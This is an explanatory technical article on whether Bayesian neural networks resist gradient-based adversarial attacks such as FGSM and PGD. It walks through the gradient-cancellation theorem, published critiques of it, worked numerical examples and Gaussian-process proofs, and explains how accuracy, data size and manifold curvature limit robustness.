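# Are Bayesian neural networks harder to attack? Adversarial robustness and training accuracy at finite data

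## What are a Bayesian neural network and an attack on one?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, instead of a fixed value for each. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks whose weights are drawn from that distribution. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, often one a person wouldn't notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Ordinary networks are easy to attack this way, but researchers disagree about whether BNNs are too.

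Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that in an idealised limit the averaging cancels the gradient that many attacks follow. They also reported that real BNNs resisted such attacks and that, with one method of computing the distribution, more accurate networks resisted better. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, extended both the proof and the experiments. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found and corrected errors in the published attack code, then successfully attacked the same kind of networks. They disputed the claim that the experiments support the theorem, but not the theorem itself. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, still described the vulnerability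 of Bayesian methods as a subject of foundational debate.

### Prior, posterior and mean prediction

A neural network is a function $f(x, w)$ of an input $x$ and weights $w$. Most of the disputed experiments use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where $x$ is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The output is a probability for each of the ten digits. A final operation called the softmax computes these probabilities from the network's raw scores, called logits.

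Ordinary training searches for one setting of $w$ that gives a low loss on the training data $D$. The loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. For classification, it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class $y$. A network trained this way is called a point-estimate or deterministic network.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the training labels if the weights were $w$. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant:

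$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Many different weight settings fit a training set about equally well, and the posterior spreads its probability over them. Carbone and colleagues describe ordinary training as crudely approximating the posterior by putting all the probability at its peak.

To predict, one draws $n$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the posterior and averages the outputs of the $n$ networks:

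$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid D)$$

This is the mean prediction. The BNN predicts the class with the highest average probability. Feng and colleagues used $n = 100$ for their predictions.

### Three ways to obtain the weights

No formula gives the exact posterior of a neural network, so the samples come from an algorithm that approximates it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the network's current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape. The landscape's height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so probable weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, computes its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in those steps. It then repeats the process with a new push. Users discard the early positions, called the burn-in, and keep later ones as samples.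 These samples follow the exact posterior if the algorithm runs long enough, which is why Feng and colleagues call HMC the gold standard. But HMC takes a lot of computation, and they put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. To save memory, they cut the MNIST training set to 10,000 images. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. Carbone and colleagues nevertheless ran HMC on a network with about 1.8 million parameters.

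Variational inference (VI) turns the problem into optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, also known as Bayes by Backprop, every weight has its own Gaussian, independent of all the others, so training adjusts a mean and a spread for each weight. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

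The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. Sampling a network afterwards takes only one draw from each Gaussian, but independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights. VI also often understates uncertainty, and Bortolussi and colleagues point out that a posterior with too little spread may behave much like a deterministic network. A later variant, function-space VI, sets up the optimisation over the functions that the weights produce rather than over the weights.

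Monte Carlo dropout needs the least change to ordinary practice. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Practitioners normally stop using it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each pass through the network uses a different random selection. The mean prediction is the average over many passes. Feng and colleagues treat the method as a particularly simple form of variational inference, and use a dropout rate of 0.1 in their experiments.

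### How an attack finds its direction

Let $x$ be an input with true class $y$. The attacker may replace $x$ with any $\tilde x$ within a distance $\epsilon$, the perturbation size. If this changes the network's prediction from right to wrong, $\tilde x$ is an adversarial example. In the experiments discussed here, $\epsilon$ usually limits the change to each pixel separately. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows every pixel to shift by a tenth of the full range. Carbone and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.1$. Feng and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and they describe these values as the most common in the robustness literature.

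The attacker looks for the $\tilde x$ with the highest loss inside the allowed region. Checking every candidate is out of the question, so most attacks use the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The attack raises every pixel with a positive gradient by $\epsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative gradient by $\epsilon$. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, so a gradient of one billionth gives the same step as a gradient of one, provided its sign is informative and the computer does not round it to zero.

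Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. The first point $x^{(0)}$ is the original image or a random point near it. PGD is usually the stronger attack because it can follow a curved loss surface. Carbone and colleagues ran PGD for 15 steps, and Feng and colleagues ran it for 40.

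All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model and, for a BNN, can draw samples from its posterior. The attacker's samples will normally differ from those used for the final prediction. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, show that this difference alone gives some protection, because the best attack direction against one set of sampled networks is not quite the best against another.

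### Two gradients to follow

With a point-estimate network there is only one loss gradient. With a BNN the attacker has a choice. Carbone and colleagues, and Bortolussi and colleagues after them, defined the attack through the average of the sampled networks' loss gradients:

$$g_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\left(f(x, w_i), y\right)$$

Feng and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the loss of the mean prediction:

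$$g_{\text{mean}} = \nabla_x L\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, w_i),\, y\right)$$

The two coincide if the loss is a linear function of the output, as Däubener and Fischer note, but in general they do not for cross-entropy. Write $p_i$ for the probability that network $i$ gives to the true class. Then

$$g_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x p_i}{p_i}, \qquad g_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{\sum_i \nabla_x p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

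The second expression, the averaged probability gradient divided by the averaged probability, is a simple case of a result that Arce and colleagues prove for general Bayesian models. It amounts to an average of the individual networks' loss gradients, weighted by $p_i$. In $g_{\text{avg}}$ all networks have equal weight, so those that already misclassify the input have a large influence because their loss is steep.

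Take a problem with two classes and two sampled networks. For some input, network 1 gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and network 2 gives it 0.3. The mean prediction is 0.55, so the BNN classifies the input correctly. Suppose the probabilities respond to two pixels as follows.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in network 1's probability per unit of brightness | −1.2 | −1.6 |
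| Change in network 2's probability per unit of brightness | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Loss gradient of network 1 | +1.50 | +2.00 |
| Loss gradient of network 2 | −2.67 | −2.00 |
| Average of the loss gradients | −0.58 | 0 |
| Gradient of the loss of the mean prediction | +0.36 | +0.91 |

For pixel A, the two gradients have opposite signs. For pixel B, the average gradient is zero, although the mean prediction is sensitive to the pixel. Suppose two attackers use FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the probabilities are approximately linear over this short range. An attacker who follows the average gradient darkens pixel A and leaves pixel B unchanged. The probabilities become 0.92 and 0.22, and the mean prediction rises to 0.57. The average loss has increased, as intended, but the BNN is now more confident in the right answer. An attacker who follows the gradient of the mean prediction brightens both pixels.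 The probabilities become 0.52 and 0.44, and their mean is 0.48, so the BNN gives the wrong answer.

The example depends on the two networks disagreeing. If every sampled network gave the true class the same probability, the weights would be equal and the two gradients would be identical. This happens in the cancellation theorem's idealised limit, where all networks from the posterior agree on every input the data source can produce. With finite data the networks disagree, so the choice of gradient matters.

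Feng and colleagues call the average gradient the weaker attack for convex losses such as cross-entropy. Jensen's inequality gives a reason to expect this for untargeted attacks, which make up most of the attacks in the dispute over BNNs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) shows, for ensembles of classifiers, that the average loss is never below the loss of the mean prediction. An untargeted attack can therefore raise the average loss without raising the loss of the mean prediction. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong class and minimises the loss for it, so lowering the average loss does limit the loss of the mean prediction. In the competition's comparison of targeted attacks, the averaged loss did better for a given number of iterations.

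Some researchers instead attack each sampled network separately and pool the outcomes. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) does this with FGSM on 100 sampled networks in a test on breast cancer data. This measures how fragile the individual networks are, not how fragile their averaged prediction is.

### What counts as robust, and what counts as accurate

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack and on $\epsilon$, so a high value may mean a robust network or a weak attack.

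For their large comparisons of accuracy and robustness, Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues used another measure, the softmax difference. For $N$ test inputs $x_j$ and their attacked versions $\tilde x_j$ it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left\| \bar f(x_j) - \bar f(\tilde x_j) \right\|_\infty$$

that is, the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the inputs. Smaller means more robust. The measure is smoother than robust accuracy, but the two can disagree. In the example above the successful attack moved the probability by only 0.07, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 would score 0.39 and leave the classification intact. A network that gave the same output for every input would have a perfect softmax difference of zero and be useless.

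Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the data used to fit the posterior, and test accuracy is the share on held-out data. MNIST and Fashion MNIST each have 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The theory concerns the loss over the whole data manifold, the set of all inputs that the data source can produce, rather than either accuracy. Almost every point in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images is meaningless static, and the images that look like handwritten digits are thought to form a much thinner set inside it. The 2020 theorem assumes networks with zero loss at every point of the data manifold.

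This is a far stronger condition than high accuracy. A prediction is correct whenever the true class gets the largest probability, so a BNN that always gave the true class a probability of 0.55 would have perfect accuracy but a loss of about 0.6 everywhere. Perfect accuracy on the training images also doesn't guarantee correct predictions between them. Test accuracy is a better guide because it samples the manifold at new points, and Bortolussi and colleagues treat high accuracy as a proxy for low loss. The HMC networks that both teams used to study shrinking gradients reached about 95% test accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion MNIST, so their loss on the manifold was still noticeably above zero.

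"Finite data" means a training set of limited size, as opposed to the large-data limit, in which the training set grows without bound until it covers the manifold and a sufficiently large network can fit all of it. Carbone and colleagues present their MNIST and Fashion MNIST experiments as the finite-data case. Those experiments also use a finite number of posterior samples and networks of finite width, whereas the theory takes the width to infinity. Carbone and colleagues estimated each attack gradient from 250 samples, Bortolussi and colleagues from 50 in their main comparison of attacks, and Feng and colleagues from 10 at each step.

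## Why should averaging over the posterior cancel the gradient an attacker follows?

Each network sampled from the posterior may be fragile, but if the networks are weak in different directions, their gradients may cancel when averaged, leaving the attacker no direction to follow. Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. argue for this result with the same first steps but justify the last step differently. Both arguments depend on the geometry of the data.

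### Directions along the data and directions off it

At a point on the data manifold, any change to the input has one part along the manifold and one part at a right angle to it. Slightly thickening the stroke of a handwritten digit stays on the manifold, because someone could have written the result, while adding faint static to the whole image leaves it. The input gradient likewise splits into a parallel gradient, which points along the manifold, and an orthogonal gradient, which points off it.

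If a network has zero loss at every point of the manifold, its loss does not change as the input moves along the manifold, so the parallel gradient of the loss is zero. If the manifold also filled the whole input space around some point, every direction there would lie along the manifold, and a gradient attack that stayed within the filled region would have no gradient to follow. A network with zero loss can therefore be vulnerable only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space. But Carbone and colleagues point out that a network may well be safe at many points of such a manifold.

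The claim of zero loss comes from earlier results on very wide networks. Under certain conditions, gradient descent with unlimited data approaches zero loss on the whole manifold as the number of hidden units grows. Sampled networks that have all reached zero loss can differ only off the manifold.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published Carbone and colleagues, suggested that the result had a simpler explanation. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, multiplied by the gradient of the prediction. For squared error on a target $y$ this is

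$$\nabla_x L = 2\,\big(f(x,w) - y\big)\,\nabla_x f(x,w)$$

Any sensible loss is lowest when the prediction matches the target, so the first factor is zero there and the loss gradient is zero in every direction. The reviewer used this in an argument about BNNs, but it also applies to a single ordinary network. With cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the logits is also zero when the loss is exactly zero.

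The objection is correct that a vanishing loss gradient at exactly zero loss is not specific to BNNs. Real networks have a small positive loss, though, so the first factor is small but not zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small factor does not protect the network. The gradient of the prediction, $\nabla_x f$, distinguishes a robust model from a fragile one, and the later theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues is about that quantity.

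### A second network with the opposite gradient

A network's function can change off the data manifold without affecting its fit. Carbone and colleagues start from a network that fits perfectly and has a non-zero orthogonal gradient at the point under attack. They add a smooth function that is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around the point, and choose its orthogonal gradient at the point so that the total changes sign. The sum gives the same outputs as the original network on all possible data. A sufficiently wide network can represent this sum, so a second setting of the weights has the same fit and the opposite orthogonal gradient.

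Bortolussi and colleagues make the step more general. They use a lemma from differential geometry by which any smooth function on the manifold extends to the whole input space with whatever orthogonal slope one likes. A wide network can then approximate both the extended function and its gradient to any desired precision. So for every vector $v$ orthogonal to the manifold there are weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that both reproduce the true function on the manifold, with

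$$\nabla^{\perp}_x f(x, w_1) = v, \qquad \nabla^{\perp}_x f(x, w_2) = -v$$

where $\nabla^{\perp}_x$ is the orthogonal gradient. The approximation result they rely on requires smooth and bounded activation functions such as tanh, whereas many of the networks in their experiments use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and is neither smooth nor bounded.

Since $v$ can be arbitrarily large, an ordinary network can learn the true function perfectly and still change its output steeply as soon as the input leaves the manifold.

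### An example with two weights

A model with two inputs and two weights shows the whole mechanism:

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose each weight has an independent standard Gaussian prior, $N(0,1)$, all data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and we have one noiseless observation, $f(1,1) = 1$. This observation requires $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ but does not restrict $w_1 - w_2$.

The gradient of $f$ with respect to the input is simply $(w_1, w_2)$. Its components along and across the line are

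$$a = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Under the prior, $a$ and $b$ are independent and each follows $N(0,1)$. The observation fixes $a$ at $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$ and doesn't change the distribution of $b$. Every network in the posterior therefore has a parallel gradient of 0.71, while the orthogonal gradient follows $N(0,1)$ across networks and averages 0.

Two of these networks, with $b = 1.2$ and $b = -1.2$, form a pair of the kind described above:

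| | Weights | Orthogonal gradient | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (0.9, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (1.35, −0.35) | +1.2 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Second network | (−0.35, 1.35) | −1.2 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Posterior average | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.1 can lower the first network's output to 0.83 by moving to (0.9, 1.1). The same move raises the second network's output to 1.17, so the mean prediction stays at 1. To lower the mean prediction, the attacker has to follow the parallel gradient to (0.9, 0.9). The output there is 0.9, which is correct because the true function on this line is $f(t,t) = t$.

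More observations on the line would not help to determine $b$, which is also why the reviewer's argument does not fully apply here. That argument relied on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which a posterior shrinks to a point as data accumulate, but here the posterior keeps its full width across the line however much data there is.

The example also suggests a possible source of an ordinary network's fragility. Gradient descent on points with $x_1 = x_2$ changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so $b$ keeps its random initial value. A penalty on large weights would shrink $b$ to zero, which gives a single network the same protection. Carbone and colleagues expect that bootstrap ensembles, which train each network on a resampled dataset, will not cancel the gradient, because resampling introduces variation along the manifold but not across it. In the two-weight model, they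 are right if all the networks start from the same weights, because they then share the same $b$.

### The posterior has to weigh both networks equally

For the average gradient to be zero, the posterior must also give equal weight to the two networks with opposite gradients. Carbone and colleagues reasoned that networks agreeing on the manifold have the same likelihood. If the prior is uninformative, meaning that it gives all weight settings the same density, these networks also have the same posterior density, so their gradients cancel. Carbone and colleagues count a uniform distribution and a wide Gaussian as uninformative.

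Another reviewer of Carbone and colleagues' paper thought the proof was incomplete because it does not show that the orthogonal gradient averages to zero over the posterior. The objection looks right. If the prior in the two-weight model is centred on (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), with the same spread, both networks in the table still fit perfectly. But the prior now favours the first, and the average orthogonal gradient is 0.71. The average can also be nonzero when the prior has mean zero but unequal variances. With variance 1 for $w_1$ and 4 for $w_2$, the posterior average of the weights is (0.2, 0.8) and the average orthogonal gradient is −0.42.

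A flat prior does not obviously fix this. A uniform density over an unbounded space of weights is not a probability distribution, and a Gaussian of any width gives higher density to small weights, so it gives the second network lower density if the added function needs larger ones. Many weight settings can also produce the same function. If the functions with gradient $v$ occupied a larger volume of weight space than those with gradient $-v$, the average would lean towards $v$ even under a flat density.

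Bortolussi and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the 2020 paper, accept the point. They write that the cancellation does not hold for every distribution over weights, and that it requires the weights with a given orthogonal gradient to have the same total probability as those with the opposite gradient. In the final version, published in a journal in 2025, they describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture that they have now proved, although the 2020 paper presented it as a theorem.

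### The proof through Gaussian processes

The new proof works with functions instead of counting weight settings. A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel $K(x, x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. A BNN with independent Gaussian priors turns into a GP as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, because its output is a sum of many small independent contributions, one from each hidden unit. This requires every first-layer weight to have the same variance and the second-layer variances to shrink in inverse proportion to the width.

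For regression, a GP's posterior mean has a closed form. With training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, targets $y$ and observation noise of variance $\sigma^2$,

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = \big(K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y$$

where $K(X,X)$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$. The average of the gradient is the gradient of the average, so in a direction $v$ the average slope is

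$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\; v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i)$$

The slope is zero whatever the coefficients are if $v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i) = 0$ for each training point.

Now assume that the data manifold is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and let $v$ be orthogonal to it. Then $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input, and $v \cdot x = 0$ for every $x$ on the subspace. If the kernel depends only on the dot product, $K(x, x') = g(x \cdot x')$, its gradient is

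$$\nabla_x K(x, x_i) = g'(x \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

This is a multiple of $x_i$, so its product with $v$ is zero, which completes the proof. The two-weight model is a special case with $K(x, x') = x \cdot x'$. Its single observation gives $K(X,X) = 2$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, so $m(x) = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, the average in the last row of the table.

Bortolussi and colleagues also state the theorem for kernels that depend on $\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)^l$ with any $l$ above 1, but for a general subspace the proof works only for $l = 2$. When $l = 2$, the gradient is a multiple of $x - x_i$, which lies in the subspace. When $l = 4$, it is a multiple of the vector of cubed differences, which usually lies outside it. For example, on the line through (1, 2), a difference of (1, 2) gives cubes of (1, 8), which is not orthogonal to $v \propto (2, -1)$. The restriction matters little in practice, since $l = 2$ includes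 the widely used Gaussian kernel.

The kernel of a wide, fully connected network has the more general form $g(x \cdot x,\; x \cdot x',\; x' \cdot x')$. Writing $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the derivatives of $g$ with respect to its first and second arguments,

$$\nabla_x K(x, x_i) = 2x\, D_1 g + x_i\, D_2 g$$

On the subspace, both $v \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x_i$ are zero, so both terms drop out. The proof extends this from the GP to networks using a known result that the posterior of a BNN converges to the posterior of its GP as the width grows. It also assumes that taking the orthogonal gradient is a bounded operation, since convergence of functions does not by itself imply convergence of their gradients.

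For two-class classification there is no closed form, but the posterior mean of the underlying score is still a weighted sum of kernel values whose weights do not depend on $x$, so the same derivative argument applies. The theorem holds for a training set of any size, but limited data affect the parallel gradient, which disappears only as the BNN comes to fit the whole manifold.

For a fully connected network and a linear subspace, a shorter argument gives the cancellation without infinite width. Let $R$ be the reflection that leaves every point of the subspace where it is and reverses every orthogonal direction. Replace the first-layer weight matrix $W$ by $WR$:

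1. An independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and equal variances for the first-layer weights gives $W$ and $WR$ the same density.
2. All training inputs lie on the subspace, so $WRx_i = Wx_i$. The outputs on the training data, and with them the likelihood, stay the same.
3. The two networks therefore have the same posterior density. They agree everywhere on the subspace and have opposite orthogonal gradients there.

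The reflection preserves volume in weight space, so it supplies the equal weighting that was missing in 2020. In the two-weight model, it swaps $w_1$ and $w_2$. Because the paired networks give identical outputs on the subspace, the cancellation extends to averaged probabilities and to both gradients that attackers of BNNs have used, the average loss gradient and the gradient of the loss of the mean prediction. The argument requires the linear subspace and a prior that treats all input directions alike.

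### The individual networks stay fragile

The proof concerns only the average of the orthogonal gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the gradient's variance is generally not zero. In the two-weight model, it is 1 in every posterior. This mechanism would not protect a BNN that used one sampled network per prediction.

They checked the prediction on a small regression problem. The data again lay on the line $x_1 = x_2$, but the target was curved, $0.2x_1^2 - x_1$. They trained BNNs with one hidden layer by HMC, ordinary networks of the same design by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the GP that corresponds to infinite width. The GP's mean orthogonal gradient was zero on the line, and its variance was positive on and off the line. The values for the networks are averages over 70 points on the line. For the BNNs, $\sigma$ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise.

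| Hidden units | BNN, σ = 0.4 | BNN, σ = 0.1 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The parallel gradients were about 1.2 for the BNNs with $\sigma = 0.4$, 1.3 for those with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1.5 for the SGD networks, almost regardless of width. The orthogonal gradients were much smaller for the BNNs than for the SGD networks, as the theory predicts. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the decline in orthogonal gradients with width to convergence towards the infinite-width limit, but this may not be the right explanation for the BNNs. If the prior gave both inputs' weights the same variance, the reflection argument makes the orthogonal gradient average to zero over the exact posterior at 16 units as well as at 512. The orthogonal gradients that remain would then come from the finite number of samples, or from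 HMC not having reached the exact posterior. The SGD networks' orthogonal gradients also shrink with width, although they involve no posterior average.

### Real data do not lie on a subspace

A linear subspace contains every sum and multiple of its points. Images of handwritten digits don't form one, because the sum of two digits is usually not a digit and the negative of an image has invalid pixel values. The proof requires one direction $v$ that is orthogonal to all the training inputs, but on a curved manifold, the direction that leads off the manifold changes from place to place.

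Bortolussi and colleagues nevertheless expect approximate cancellation. They argue that with many kernels, only training points close to $x$ influence the prediction at $x$. It would then be enough for $v$ to be nearly orthogonal to the manifold near $x$.

A circle of radius $r$ shows how good the approximation is. With a distance-based kernel, a training point $x_i$ contributes to the orthogonal slope in proportion to $v \cdot (x - x_i)$. If $v$ points straight out from the circle at $x$ and $x_i$ is another point on the circle at distance $d$, this product is $d^2/2r$. For a radius of 1, it is 0.02 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.5 at a distance of 1. The cancellation is therefore nearly complete if the kernel's range is short compared with the radius of curvature, and poor otherwise. The Gaussian kernel can meet this condition because its range is adjustable. The linear kernel of the two-weight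 model has unlimited range, and the kernel of a wide ReLU network does not fall to zero with distance either, although the fitted coefficients may still reduce the influence of distant points. The theorem does not establish how strongly the manifold of a real image dataset curves relative to the effective range of a real network, which has to be measured.

### The gradient returns away from the subspace

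Even for data on a perfect subspace, the cancellation holds only at points on it. Consider a point $x = p + sv$ at distance $s$ from the nearest point $p$ of the subspace, with $v$ of length 1. Now $v \cdot x$ equals $s$ instead of 0, and the first term of the network kernel's gradient no longer drops out:

$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = 2s \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, D_1 g(x \cdot x,\; x \cdot x_i,\; x_i \cdot x_i)$$

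The reflection argument gives the same result. The mean prediction is the same at distance $s$ on either side, so its slope is zero at $s = 0$, but not necessarily further out. Only kernels that depend on the dot product alone have $D_1 = 0$ and give a mean prediction that is flat at every distance.

How much this helps an attacker depends on the kernel. Suppose the data again lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, with two noise-free observations on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1 from it. The first has the value 1 and the second has the value −3. The attacker starts at the first point and moves perpendicular to the line. The table compares a GP with the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$ and the GP of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases.

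| Distance from the line | Gaussian kernel: mean | Gaussian kernel: slope | ReLU network: mean | ReLU network: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.61 | 0.86 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.27 | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.57 |

With the Gaussian kernel, moving off the subspace multiplies the mean by $e^{-s^2/2}$. The prediction shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so a classifier based on the sign would lose confidence but predict the same class. The ReLU network has no such common factor for all training points, and its mean crosses zero just before a distance of 3. The example shows that a prediction that is flat on the subspace can still be wrong off it. It doesn't show that small changes suffice, because a move of three times the length of the input is far larger than an adversarial perturbation.

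FGSM computes its only gradient at the original input, where the orthogonal part is zero. PGD can start from a random point nearby, which will almost never lie on the subspace. Even without a random start, PGD can leave the subspace, because taking the signs of a gradient changes its direction. If the data lie on the line through the origin and (1, 2), a purely parallel gradient points along (1, 2), but its signs are (1, 1). With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an FGSM step ends up 0.045 off the line. From there, the next PGD step can follow an orthogonal gradient, even though that gradient may be tiny at first.

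MNIST is a real example of data on a subspace, because some pixels near the border are black, with value 0, in every training image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) examines how BNNs handle these pixels. The first-layer weights attached to such a pixel are multiplied by zero in every training image, so they don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats them as independent of the other weights, their posterior is identical to their prior, just as $b$ kept its $N(0,1)$ distribution in the two-weight model. This holds for a network of any width.

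Izmailov and colleagues then prove that the mean prediction of a ReLU network depends on the pixel once it is no longer black, even though the random weights average to zero. For example, suppose a hidden unit receives 1 from the rest of the image, and the pixel's weight follows $N(0,1)$. While the pixel is black, the unit outputs 1. At full brightness, the unit's input is 1 plus a random number with mean zero, but ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so the average output rises to 1.08. A network at the peak of the posterior, by contrast, ignores the pixel. Its weights for the pixel are zero because a Gaussian prior penalises weights that do nothing for the fit.

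The effect can be large when the inputs change a lot. Izmailov and colleagues trained small convolutional BNNs on MNIST with HMC and tested them on images with added fog or increased brightness. A BNN with a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, did no better than random guessing on these images, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. They note that adversarial perturbations are generally much smaller than these corruptions. Their result is compatible with the theorem because the average is flat near the subspace.

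## Where does accuracy enter when data, width and samples are finite?

If the data manifold is a linear subspace, the orthogonal gradient cancels for a training set of any size, however badly the BNN classifies, so accuracy can matter only along the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that with limited data the parallel gradient points only towards places on the manifold where the loss is higher. If the loss is small everywhere on the manifold, there are no such places. They state this conclusion for the orthogonal gradient, but the argument makes sense only for the parallel one.

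The loss on the whole manifold of a real dataset can't be measured, so they use accuracy as a "proxy of the loss and of convergence". Carbone and colleagues had written, more cautiously, that high accuracy "might be a good indicator of robustness", and acknowledged that there is no rigorous diagnostic for how close a real network is to the limit. Accuracy is thus a proxy both for low loss, which should shrink the parallel gradient, and for closeness to the idealised posterior, in which the orthogonal gradients cancel.

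### Accuracy along the manifold

If a network classifies every point of the manifold correctly, no change that stays on the manifold can cause an error, however large the gradient is. Accuracy is therefore the right quantity to measure for these attacks, but it has to be perfect to rule them out, because test accuracy is an average over the manifold and an attacker looks for the worst point within reach.

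Suppose all inputs lie on a line and the network is wrong on intervals of length 0.002, one every 0.2. The intervals cover 1% of the line, so test accuracy is 99%. But every input lies within 0.1 of an interval, so robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is zero. Training accuracy is even less informative, because a training set of 50 random points has a 60% chance of missing every interval, in which case training accuracy is 100%.

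The gaps between training points are wide when the manifold has many dimensions. If the manifold of handwritten digits had ten dimensions, the 60,000 training images of MNIST would be enough for a grid with about three points along each dimension, since $3^{10}$ is roughly 60,000. Halving the gaps would take about a thousand times as many images.

A small loss does not guarantee a small gradient either. Take squared error along a line with position $t$, and suppose the prediction differs from the truth by $a \sin(t/a^2)$ for some small number $a$. Then

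$$L(t) = a^2 \sin^2(t/a^2), \qquad L'(t) = \sin(2t/a^2)$$

The loss never exceeds $a^2$, which can be arbitrarily small, but its gradient repeatedly reaches 1. For $a = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.0001 everywhere.

Smoothness closes this gap. Suppose that the second derivative of the loss is never larger than $M$. A step of length $|L'|/M$ against the gradient then lowers the loss by at least $L'^2/2M$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so

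$$|L'| \le \sqrt{2ML}$$

With $M = 1$, a loss of 0.02 allows a gradient of up to 0.2. Because of the square root, reducing the bound on the gradient tenfold requires reducing the loss a hundredfold. A BNN's prior may well favour smooth functions, and averaging may smooth them further, but then the argument for robustness depends on smoothness as well as accuracy.

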